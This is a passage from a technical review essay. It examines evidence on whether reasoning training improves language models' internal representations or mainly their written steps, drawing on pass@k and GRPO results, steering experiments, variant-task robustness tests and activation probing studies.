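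Other replies dispute the finding itself. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite studies that reached more favourable conclusions by also judging the written steps, or by running reinforcement learning for longer under careful control. Their own explanation for the limit concerns how a common training method, GRPO, learns from a problem. The model makes a group of G attempts, each of which earns a reward r of 1 or 0, and the method scores each attempt relative to its group:

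advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails, each reward equals the group average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A group is useful only if it contains both a success and a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of this in a group of G attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. With groups of eight, it is 99% when p is one half, 8% when p is 1%, and zero when the model never succeeds, so ordinary reinforcement learning gets no signal from problems the model can't solve.

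Cai and colleagues got around this by adding a teacher's solutions to the training. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions to 20 to 43 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Before training, the models had failed to solve 538 test problems in 256 attempts. After training, they could solve 226 of these but failed on 38 that they had solved before, leaving 350 unsolved.

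These results show that training can raise the limit Yue and colleagues found, but not that reinforcement learning alone can raise it, because the teacher's solutions added outside material. Some of the starting scores also look too low. One of the five models was already a reasoning model, yet before the training it solved only 15% of MATH-500 on the first try and none of the 2024 AIME problems. Even the smallest distilled model tested by Venhoff and colleagues scored 93% on MATH-500. The set-up probably lowered the model's scores, perhaps through a tight length limit or a strict answer format. If so, some of the problems that "became solvable" may have been solvable before the training.

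Ordinary reinforcement learning also did better on some tests than its average suggests. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME problems from 12% to 37%, more than the assisted method did. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth over 3 percentage points.

### Why repeated attempts reveal little about counting

Guessing matters much more in letter counting, where only a few answers are plausible. A model that picks at random from one, two, three and four has a 99% chance (1 − 0.75^16) of giving the right answer at least once in 16 attempts.

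One correct count in 16 tries doesn't show that an ordinary model could already count and that reasoning training only made the ability more reliable, because a model with no ability to count would get the same score by guessing. Reading the written steps, as Yue and colleagues did, would help distinguish counting from guessing. So would asking for the counts of ten words in one reply and accepting the reply only if all ten are right. A guesser with four options per word would then succeed about once in a million attempts, so a success within 128 attempts would be evidence that the model can count.

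### Learning when to take a step

Venhoff and colleagues used a test of what a reasoning model has learned that doesn't depend on repeated sampling. They tried to reproduce the difference between a pretrained model and the reasoning model trained from it, using a small set of components. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's output into between 5 and 15 types of reasoning step, such as checking a result or going back after an approach fails. For each type, they found a direction in the pretrained model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) that pushes the model towards that type of step.

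Then they had the pretrained model generate text while the trained model ran alongside it. When the two disagreed on the next token, a classifier used the trained model's activations to pick the type of step, and the researchers added the matching direction to the pretrained model's activations. Otherwise, the pretrained model continued without steering. If the pretrained model can already carry out each type of step and only fails to use it at the right time, this steering should bring it close to the trained model. The table gives results on MATH-500 for three reasoning models trained from Qwen2.5-32B.

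| Reasoning model | Its training | Parent alone | Parent with steering | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill | Worked solutions | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ | Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across all model sizes and three mathematics benchmarks, steering the parent closed about 76% of the gap to models trained only by reinforcement learning and 11% of the gap to distilled ones. For the reinforcement-learning models, steering acted on only 5 to 12% of tokens. Steering in random directions made the parent do worse than no steering. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation also changes the steps themselves.

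The conclusion fits that of Yue and colleagues, but the 76% figure is generous because it includes very small models, for which the whole gap on MATH-500 was sometimes only 9 points. For the two larger reinforcement-learning models, steering closed between 49% and 60% of the gap on the two harder benchmarks, so much of what they learned remains unexplained. The steered model also depends on the trained one to choose every intervention, and choosing the next step may be the hardest part of solving a problem. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the poor result for the distilled models may partly reflect a failure to find good steering directions.

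If they are right about distillation, the examples matter most for distilled reasoning models, such as the smaller Qwen3 models. These models' advantage may come largely from methods in the teacher's solutions that non-reasoning models of the same size were not trained on.

### Answers given without steps

PapersToAGI predicted that reasoning training would improve a model even when it writes no steps. The closest thing to a controlled test of this in *Olmo 3* compares two versions of an early form of the 7-billion-weight Instruct model. Ettinger and colleagues trained one from the base model and the other from a model that had already learned from long reasoning traces. The second version scored 3.3 points higher on average. It gained 5.6 points on mathematics and 4.7 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 0.1 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

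So reasoning training can benefit a model that no longer writes a separate reasoning section. The benefit could come from longer written working rather than from the model's internal state, because instruct models still write out their working on mathematics problems and the comparison doesn't control for its length. The second version also had more training, and a similar amount of training on other material might have helped it too.

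Factual questions are a better test in one respect, because an ordinary model usually answers them in a few words. On PopQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3.1 Think scored 30.9% and Instruct scored 25.0%. Qwen3 32B, a hybrid model, had a gap nearly as large, scoring 30.7% with reasoning on and 25.9% with it off. Qwen3 uses the same weights in both modes, so training can't explain its gap. Written steps could therefore account for most of OLMo's gap too, rather than any improvement in memory from Think's extra training.

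Other studies also find that reasoning steps help models recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models did 6.9% worse on average when they were made to leave their reasoning section empty. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes the benefit, which appears even on questions that involve no calculation, to two causes. The extra tokens let the network do more computation, much as filler dots do, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. When a model invents one of those related facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

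The stages of OLMo's training give some evidence against PapersToAGI's prediction. In the last stage, reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-weight Instruct model's score on the 2025 AIME problems from 23.3% to 57.9%, but its PopQA score fell from 28.5% to 25.0%. In the 7-billion-weight model, AIME rose from 20.4% to 32.5% while PopQA fell from 20.7% to 14.1%. If rewarding correct answers made a model's beliefs more coherent in general, factual accuracy should have risen along with mathematical accuracy. But the models may have declined to answer more often rather than made more false statements. The stage also rewarded following instructions and good conversation, so it was not purely reasoning training.

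The gains in factual recall in *Beyond Reasoning* don't contradict this, because that training rewarded correct answers to factual questions, given without intermediate steps. Both results make sense if reinforcement learning mainly improves what it rewards. Epoch AI's survey of benchmarks also supports this explanation. Reasoning models were far ahead of others on competition mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have put in a lot of effort, but barely ahead in creative writing or in guessing where someone took a photograph.

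A result from *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* also suggests that skill at reasoning about mathematics doesn't carry over fully to recalling facts. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the recall of models that already reasoned by default, though only by 0.8%. The paper infers that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code had not taught the models to reason about facts as well as they could.

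### Reasoning that leaks into the "off" mode

Switching off a hybrid model's reasoning is an imperfect way to test direct answers, because the training that teaches a model to reason also affects how it writes with reasoning off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that current hybrids separate the two modes only partly, and that habits from the reasoning mode show up when it is off. After standard hybrid training, a model answering MATH-500 with reasoning off produced words such as "wait", which usually mark a model reconsidering, 5,917 times, or about 12 times per problem if it answered each of the 500 problems once.

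The study reduced this leakage by changing the training data. It used more data overall and more direct answers, used different questions for the direct and reasoned answers, and taught the model to reason before teaching it to switch between modes. The count of such words fell to 522, and the average length of an answer with reasoning off fell from 1,085 to 585, without much loss of accuracy in either mode.

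Leaked reasoning steps, like other steps a model writes unasked, make its direct answers look better than they are. If a hybrid with reasoning off beats an older non-reasoning model, someone could easily credit the hybrid's internal state with work it did in writing. The stable accuracy suggests that the leaked second thoughts contributed little on MATH-500, but the comparison is still unreliable because a 585-token answer has room for a complete worked solution.

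Isolating the effect of reasoning training on internal state would require forcing short answers from the same model before and after the training. *Reading Between the Dots* comes close by comparing Kimi K2 with K2.5, but those two models may differ in many ways besides reasoning training.

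## Whether the advantage survives unusual versions of the same task

GPT-5 Chat could count the r's in "strawberry" but often miscounted the b's in "blueberry", so it had probably learned something about one word rather than a way of counting. Researchers can test for this by taking a task with a definite rule, changing something irrelevant to the rule, and seeing whether accuracy changes. A model that has the rule for making acronyms should do as well with the second letter of each word as with the first, and its accuracy shouldn't depend on how likely the acronym looks. By this standard, Claude Sonnet 5 has no fully general rule for counting, since its counting capacity depended on which symbols it was counting.

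A drop in performance on an unusual variant of a task doesn't prove that a model lacks the rule. Most people know the order of the alphabet but recite it backwards slowly and with mistakes.

### Rare tasks and improbable answers

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (October 2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, on five tasks that each have a common and a rare form. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, which turns "cat" into "png", is common in internet text. A shift of 12, which turns it into "omf", is rare but no harder to undo. Five older models had done much worse on the rare form of at least some tasks. o1-preview did about equally well on both forms of each task. For example, it scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters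 of words and 99.9% when using the second letters.

o1-preview still decoded fewer ciphers when the answer was improbable, with 92% correct when the hidden message was a highly probable sentence and 47% when it was a highly improbable one. In the same group's earlier tests, GPT-4 scored 51% and 13%, respectively.

The improvement was more uneven than it looks from these percentages. If a message counts as correct only when every letter is right, accuracy again follows (1 − g)^N, with N letters and an error rate of g per letter. The logarithm of accuracy is then about −Ng, so for messages of equal length the ratio of two logarithms gives the ratio of the error rates. For o1-preview, ln 0.47 / ln 0.92 is about 9, so it made roughly nine times as many errors per letter on improbable messages. For GPT-4 the ratio is about 3. Compared with GPT-4, o1-preview cut the error rate about eightfold on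 probable messages but less than threefold on improbable ones. The calculation is rough, because a model that writes a likelier word instead of the correct one gets several letters wrong at once. But it suggests that o1-preview improved most where a plausible guess is likely to be right.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity may arise because the model favours probable text as it writes each step, or because it favours lines of reasoning that lead to probable answers. They couldn't tell which, because OpenAI hides o1's written steps and reveals only their length in tokens. On ciphers and acronyms, o1-preview used far more tokens for the rare form than for the common one, even though its accuracy was nearly the same on both. On the other three tasks, it used about the same number for both forms.

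The older models came from several companies, and none was known to share a base model with o1-preview. The study therefore can't show whether reasoning training, writing out steps or simply a newer base model closed the gap between common and rare versions of the same task.

### Changing only the numbers

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in a problem without changing its difficulty. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. In 60 attempts at each version, GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. That difference is too large to be chance. Trouble with arithmetic or family relations can't explain it either, because the swings mostly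 disappeared on control questions such as how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer.

The tests of reasoning models used newer versions of the problem, which were less likely to be in the training data. R1 got 58.8% right on a version that replaces siblings with friends. Over three such problems, the largest non-reasoning models, including V3, averaged well below 20%. V3 and R1 were built from the same pretrained model, and the prompts let both write out steps, so this is good evidence that reasoning training improved the procedure the model writes out. It isn't conclusive, because the comparison didn't control for answer length. R1's accuracy also still varied strongly with the numbers in the problem, which should have made no difference.

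Reasoning training didn't always help. Two Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion weights had both learned from worked solutions by DeepSeek's reasoning models. On the problem about friends, s1.1-32B scored 69.8% and DeepSeek's own distilled model scored 0.3%, even though the distilled model did better on the 2024 AIME competition mathematics problems, with 72.6% against 64.7%. Its near-zero score on the friends problem suggests that it made the same mistake nearly every time, such as leaving Alice out of the count.

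A model can also pass this kind of test because it trained on the template. Nezhurina and colleagues published the original Alice problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, solved it almost perfectly with any numbers, and also when Bob replaced Alice, but did badly on an unpublished version with both characters. The researchers then reproduced this pattern by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy on the original rose from near zero to nearly perfect on most sets of numbers, and it did well on the Bob version but failed the version with both characters. Steady results across different numbers can therefore come from learning one template. o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the newer problems with only small swings, but these results are hard to interpret because the models' training data are secret.

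### Puzzles made easy

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited well-known puzzles to make them trivial. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The solver has to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

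Each meeting takes one from two of the counts and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons end up maroon, the purple and yellow counts are both zero, so their difference is zero. At least two of the starting counts must therefore differ by a multiple of three. Here the differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

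The edited puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can meet a yellow one, and after those 15 meetings all the chameleons are maroon. o1 answered yes, but it used an argument like the one for the original puzzle. It concluded that the outcome was possible because it found no contradiction, which doesn't follow, and it never mentioned pairing the chameleons up.

The researchers also had models rewrite 64 of the easy puzzles in a new setting, such as football fans who change teams, and then checked the results. If a model fails the easy puzzle but solves the rewritten one, the familiar wording probably misled it.

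| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

Every model scored higher in the new setting than with the familiar wording. The difference was between 5 and 9 points for o3, R1 and o1, compared with 17 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 19 for GPT-4o. This might mean that reasoning models rely less on remembered solutions, but the difference for Claude without reasoning was only 8 points, and a single puzzle is worth 1.6. The two Gemini models are the closest to a matched pair, and the reasoning one did worse on both easy versions. Malek and colleagues nevertheless list it among the reasoning models that they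 say beat the rest on easy puzzles. They also report that scores fell by 9.1 to 54 points from the original to the easy versions on the full set of 97 puzzles, but the scores they report give a range of 13 to 62.

The answers themselves give more direct evidence that the models recalled solutions. On 22 of the 97 easy puzzles, o1 answered incorrectly with a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's, and GPT-4o did so on 31. Reasoning models can evidently write out a remembered solution step by step, and when they do, the steps don't prevent the error.

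Malek and colleagues also extended the strawberry question by asking how many times a letter occurs in a paragraph. Given five attempts at each of 20 short paragraphs, o1 answered correctly at least once for all 20, GPT-4o for three and R1 for one. On 20 longer paragraphs, o1 again got them all and R1 got none. The best and worst results came from the two reasoning models, o1 and R1, so the label "reasoning model" predicts very little on this task.

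Renaming the symbols in a logic problem gave less clear results. Models had to pick the negation of a formula whose parts were named with single letters, words about films or random 20-character strings. Malek and colleagues write that all models did best with letters and worst with random strings. In their results for the longest formulas, however, o1 scored 75% with letters, 80% with film words and 62% with random strings, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did equally well with letters and random strings. With letters, R1 scored 15% on the shortest formulas and 82% on the longest. Its logical ability can't plausibly explain that pattern, so something probably went wrong with the format or scoring of its answers.

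These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones still have trouble with questions that look misleadingly familiar. *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026) tested nine leading models on genuine riddles and on look-alikes that call for a literal answer. Average accuracy was 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the look-alikes. Given the first 40% of a riddle, models could reproduce the rest almost word for word in up to 43% of cases. Models that did this more often also solved more of the real riddles (correlation 0.88), but stronger models might be better at both recalling and solving riddles. The drop on look-alikes is better evidence that models were matching a familiar form.

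### Formal logic and everyday judgement

In the tests described so far, the changed version had one correct answer. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) instead tests models on inferences where formal logic and everyday judgement can disagree. The models had to say whether one statement follows from another in 200 items, 20 for each of ten inference patterns. The table shows how often the models' answers matched everyday judgement. The non-reasoning models were prompted to work step by step.

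| Formal logic | Everyday judgement | OLMo Think | OLMo Instruct | Qwen3 reasoning | Qwen3 non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rejects | Rejects | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Accepts | Rejects | 23% | 43% | 3% | 67% |
| Rejects | Accepts | 35% | 48% | 40% | 55% |

The two OLMo models are siblings, and the Qwen3 models probably are too. The listed size of the Qwen3 reasoning model, 80 billion weights, looks like a mistake, because the version named in the results and sample answers has 30 billion, the same as the non-reasoning model.

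The reasoning models answered every question correctly where the two standards agree, and mostly followed formal logic where they disagree. One of the paper's examples starts from the true statement that 2 + 2 does not equal 5, and concludes that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. In classical logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. A is false here, so the conclusion follows whether or not there is a blue car. Most people would reject it, because they expect the two halves of a conditional to be related.

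Accepting this inference doesn't show a worse grasp of conditionals. A logic teacher would mark it correct, and whether one statement "follows from" another sounds like a question from a logic class. A better test is whether a model can apply the other convention when told to.

When told to judge as people naturally would, OLMo Think matched everyday judgement on 75% of the disputed items, up from 31% without that instruction, while Instruct matched it on 64%. Part of this lead came from Instruct answering "undetermined" more often. Counting only definite answers, the figures are 75% and 70%. When told to use strict formal logic, both models followed it on about 92% of the disputed items. So for this pair, the original gap came mostly from a different default convention rather than a worse model of everyday inference.

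The same explanation doesn't fit all reasoning models. OpenAI's two open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, matched everyday judgement on only about half of the disputed items, even when told to use it. The reasoning version of Qwen3 reached 76%, but the non-reasoning version reached 80%. These models may have trouble setting formal rules aside, or their everyday judgement may differ from the labels. The researchers took the everyday labels from the literature on logic and language and acknowledge that nobody has checked the individual items with large numbers of people. Some labels are debatable, such as the one that treats "you may take the train" as implying that you may also not take it.

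### Two studies of theory of mind

In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In the classic false-belief test, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and someone else moves it. The test-taker must predict where the character will look for it on returning. The test is so famous that models have surely seen it in training, which makes altered versions more informative.

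In January 2026, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* tested Claude with reasoning on and off, using 14 newly written questions based on such alterations. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning and 7 without. All of the difference came from six questions on which it got half marks without reasoning. In one example, Jake fills a shoe box with toys and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude first said he believes the box contains shoes, but corrected itself when asked why. It could already solve the problem but needed to write more text to do so. This supports the paper's conclusion that reasoning made Claude more robust without giving it a new ability, though the evidence is only suggestive with so few questions.

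All the models failed, or nearly failed, two of the seven kinds of alteration. In both, the returning character can see where the object is, because it is in a transparent container or on a piece of furniture instead of inside it. In its reasoning, Claude called one such story a "classic false belief task", and it gave the answer that fits the standard version. The paper suggests that the models fail because they can't picture the scene, but reusing a familiar solution would produce the same mistake, as it did on the easy puzzles.

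Scores by Kim and colleagues (2025), which the same paper reprints, suggest that this problem is wider. Their test includes some stories in which a character's belief is false and others in which it is true. o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones, while GPT-4o got 38.5% and 80.5%. When o3-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its false-belief score rose from 62.5% to 99.5% and its true-belief score fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, so its average stayed at 64%. More reasoning mainly made o3-mini treat characters as mistaken, whether or not they were.

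A second study, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, February 2026), seems to contradict the first. It compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three benchmarks. HiToM has questions about beliefs nested up to four deep, ToMATO about speakers in a conversation, and ToMBench about a broad range of mental states.

| Benchmark | V3 | R1 | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
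|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 69% | 55% | 56% | 48% | 59% | 68% |
| ToMATO | 78% | 75% | 71% | 65% | 73% | 71% |
| ToMBench | 76% | 80% | 67% | 73% | 75% | 78% |

R1 did poorly on HiToM because of the deeper questions. With four levels of nesting, it scored 20% and V3 scored 61%. Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning hurts performance on social questions because it leads models to abandon initial answers that were correct.

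A length limit may explain much of this. The experiment capped replies at 2,048 tokens wherever the model's settings allowed it. R1's wrong answers on HiToM clustered between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, or 2,000 to 2,500 tokens at about four characters per token. The cap could therefore have cut off many of these replies before R1 gave an answer. When Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and forced an answer, its score rose from 48% to 71%, well above its score without reasoning. Harmful overthinking would produce this result, but so would a cap that normally cuts off the answer.

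Gong and colleagues also removed the multiple-choice options from HiToM. R1's accuracy rose from 55% to 69% and that of Qwen3-8B with reasoning from 48% to 63%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 56% to 51%. They infer that reasoning models search the options for something that fits instead of working out the answer, and their examples of written reasoning support this. But the gains could also have come from fewer replies hitting the cap, if removing the options shortened the reasoning.

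The token limit probably matters less on ToMATO, where R1's errors were less concentrated in very long replies. The reasoning models still scored 2 to 6 points lower there, but this gap is small, given that the paper's scores for the same model on HiToM can differ by 3 to 6 points between experiments. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Reasoning helped Claude a little with short altered stories, and it had no consistent effect on long benchmarks with a tight token limit.

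### Scores near the top or bottom

Some variant tests are too easy to detect a difference. McCoy and colleagues suspected this when o1-preview did equally well on common and rare forms, so they made two of the tasks harder. The model had seemed to sort words as easily in reverse alphabetical order as in alphabetical order. When all the words began with "i", so that it had to compare later letters, it did substantially better in alphabetical order. It also did better on the common cipher than on the rare one once the hidden messages were less probable.

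Errors add up over many steps, so a difference in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar versions of a task can be much easier to see when the task is long. A model that made an error on 0.1% of steps in the familiar version and 0.3% in the unfamiliar one would complete ten steps without an error 99% and 97% of the time, but 200 steps only 82% and 55% of the time.

Very low scores limit how much a model's accuracy can vary between variants. If its average accuracy over several variants is p, the standard deviation between them can't exceed √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for an average of 50% but only 0.3 for an average of 10%. V3's low scores on the Alice problems left little room for variation, so R1's large swings don't mean that R1 was less consistent than V3 in any useful sense.

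Several reasoning models do worse on altered versions of a problem that are no harder than the original, which is evidence that they depend on its familiar form. The drop doesn't show whether a model misrepresents the problem as soon as it reads it, or represents it correctly and then drifts into a remembered solution while writing. Making the model answer both versions immediately, without reasoning first, could test the first possibility, but none of these experiments made that comparison.

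## What measurements inside the networks show

If a model's weights are public, researchers can record its activations as it processes and generates text, so they don't have to infer its internal state from its answers.

### Reading a quantity and testing whether the network uses it

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity from a network's activations. For example, researchers might test whether the activations at one position in the text, a list of 4,000 numbers, contain the number of r's in a word. A linear probe has one set of 4,000 weights for each possible count. It multiplies the activations by each set, adds up the results and picks the count with the highest total. If it does well on words outside its training set, the activations contain information about the count.

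The network may not have counted anything, though. If its activations record how many r's each token contains, the probe can add these numbers up itself. Even if the network has the total, it may not use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation inert in a given context if a probe can read it but it plays no causal role in the response.

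To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers change its activations and check whether its answer changes. They can remove a component's contribution (ablation), push activations in a chosen direction (steering), or copy activations from one run into another. For example, suppose a model is asked to count the records in a text that contains five. If it answers seven after activations are copied in from a text with seven, those activations carry something that determines the answer.

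Shan and colleagues could read a count from the models' activations but could not control it. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with reasoning off, a regression on the activations at the end of each record predicted how many records had appeared so far. Its R² was 0.91 for Qwen and 0.83 for Gemma, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. On prompts with three records, they then steered the activations at the last record towards higher or lower counts. Gemma's answer never changed. Qwen's sometimes did, but steering towards a higher count mostly changed it from three to two.

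### The state before the first written step

PapersToAGI's claim about internal state implies that reasoning training improves what a network represents right after it reads a question. *Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this most directly. It compared seven Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion weights each: the general pretrained model, a version further pretrained on mathematics, an instruction-tuned version of each, and three reasoning models. Two of the reasoning models learned from R1's worked solutions and the third from reinforcement learning.

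The tasks were zebra puzzles (working out from clues who lives in which house), long chains of syllogisms, competition mathematics, and factual questions that need little reasoning. Every question was true-or-false or multiple-choice, so that a probe could choose among a few fixed answers. Counting difficulty levels separately, there were 16 tests.

Zhang and colleagues gave each network only the problem and probed the final layer at the last token. An ordinary linear probe can't handle questions in which the house or person varies, so they put trainable marker tokens around those details. They also trained a small adjustment to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent the tokens in the network, and left all other weights unchanged. The table shows the largest improvement, in percentage points, of any of the other six models over the general pretrained one.

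| Task | Probe on the question alone | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles, six tests | 1.6 to 5.3 | 12.8 to 33.2 |
| Syllogism chains, six tests | 0 to 3.6 | 11.2 to 20.0 |
| Factual questions, two tests | 2.4 and 4.2 | 10.8 and 32.2 |
| Mathematics, true or false | 10.8 | 49.1 |
| Mathematics, two options | 12.1 | 54.3 |

Outside mathematics, probe accuracy rose by at most about 5 points, while the accuracy of written answers rose far more. On some of the zebra and mathematics tests, reasoning training lowered probe accuracy. The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion weights and in smaller Qwen models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains in reasoning don't come mainly from a better internal state at the start.

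The apparent exception in mathematics may not come from reasoning training. The best of the six models could be one that benefited from further pretraining on mathematics. The Llama group had no model with this extra pretraining, and its probes improved by only 4.2 and 1.9 points on the two mathematics tests. But the smaller Qwen group had one, and its probes improved by only 4.5 and 1.9 points, so this explanation is uncertain.

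The gains in written answers also overstate how much reasoning improved. A gain of 54.3 points means that the pretrained model scored at most 45.7%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. It probably often failed to give an answer in the required form. Some of the gain must have come from learning to answer in that form, which a probe doesn't require.

The syllogism results are weak evidence about the effect of training. On four of the six tests, the probe already scored 100% on the pretrained model, so further training could not raise the score. The probe may also have solved part of the task itself. As a control, Zhang and colleagues probed a network with random weights. They describe the results as close to guessing, which is true of most tests, but on two of the multiple-choice syllogism tests the probe scored 55% and 57%, where guessing gives 25%.

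In 10 of the 16 tests, the probe on the question alone did better than the model's written answers. The researchers take this as evidence of hidden reasoning ability. But the probe was trained on between about 7,000 and 20,000 labelled examples of the task, and it could have learned regularities in them that the model doesn't use.

A flat probe score doesn't rule out a better task model either, because Zhang and colleagues probed only the final layer. That layer prepares the next token, and information about the task may be clearer earlier in the network. When Dai and Fan read counts from the activations of six models, the share of exact readings was highest in early layers and 20 to 50 percentage points lower by the last layer. A probe for the final answer could also miss a better representation of the problem, such as a more accurate record of the clues in a zebra puzzle. Zhang and colleagues'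 study is good evidence against a large improvement in how readily the answer can be read from the final layer, but weaker evidence about the rest of the network.

### What the content of the steps adds

Zhang and colleagues repeated the probing with more and more of the models' written steps added to the input, up to 5,120 tokens. On zebra puzzles and mathematics, the correct answer became easier to read from the models' internal states, especially in the two distilled reasoning models. On the factual questions, readability changed little. On the syllogisms, the answer was almost perfectly readable at the start and became harder to read as steps were added, most of all in the strongest reasoning models.

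The starting state hardly predicted whether a model would answer correctly. If it determined the answer, the probe should nearly always give the correct option a higher probability on a question the model got right than on one it got wrong. Across the reasoning tasks, the probe did so in 46 to 61% of such pairs, where chance is 50%. When it read the state after the written steps instead, it did so in 62 to 95% of pairs. So the models were not simply outputting an answer that was present in the final layer from the start.

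Zhang and colleagues kept the instruction-tuned model fixed and replaced its written steps with other text, to separate the effect of the steps' content from that of the extra computation. The model's state didn't improve when the replacement was a row of dots of the same length, a repeat of the question, or reasoning about an unrelated problem. Some larger models gain from filler, so extra computation may matter more for them. When the model read steps written by another model, its state became closer to the other model's state than to the one its own steps produced. Even the pretrained model reached a better state after reading R1's steps than after reading its own.

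They conclude that the change in state comes more from the content of the steps than from added computation or differences in weights. The improvement may sometimes have a simple explanation, since written reasoning often includes the answer before it ends. Once "Alice lives in the first house" appears in the text, a probe can succeed if the network merely retains that sentence. But the comparison separates the model that writes the steps from the model that reads them, and an untrained model can benefit from reading steps that a trained model wrote.

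### Counting with and without a written list

The counting experiments show in more detail how a written list changes the computation. Shan and colleagues examined two hybrid models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, as the models counted city records in passages of about 10,000 tokens. The researchers focused on attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that each gather information from other positions.

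With reasoning off, certain heads spread their attention over many records at once just before the answer. If a head gives the share p₁ of its attention on records to the first one, p₂ to the second and so on, the effective number of records it attends to is

exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ).

The effective number of records equals ten if the head divides its attention equally among ten records, and one if it attends to a single record. Among the heads that did this most, the effective number averaged about 80% of the records in the passage. Ablating these heads changed Qwen's count by an average of 55% of the true number, and Gemma's by 25%, compared with 4% and 6% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

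Neighbouring counts are harder to tell apart in the activations when the counts are high. From the lowest counts to the highest, the spread of the activations grew about eightfold relative to the gap between neighbouring counts, mainly because the gap shrank to 6% of its initial size in Qwen and 11% in Gemma. This is consistent with how quickly direct answers become less accurate as the number of records rises.

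With reasoning on, the models list the records, and certain attention heads attend mostly to the next record. In one example, a Qwen head gave that record about 90% of the attention it paid to all ten. To measure how distinct the internal states for different counts were, Shan and colleagues averaged the activations for each running count from one to ten, then assigned new activations to the nearest average. This method identified the running count 98% of the time for a set of Qwen's lists, compared with 46% for the same passages with reasoning off.

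The 98% figure exaggerates the difference. It comes from correct lists in which Qwen had numbered every item, so the count was already visible in the text. The comparison also uses different layers and different positions. The measurements were taken at records in the passage with reasoning off, and at items in the written list with reasoning on. The table gives the broader results, where guessing would score 10%.

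| Where the activations come from | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the passage, reasoning off | 46% | 40% |
| Items in written lists, reasoning on | 59% | 72% |
| Items in unnumbered lists of ten, reasoning on | 70% | 48% |
| Items in unnumbered lists, reasoning off | 69% | 57% |

The states are more distinct in the lists in every case, including lists without numbers, but by 8 to 32 points rather than 52.

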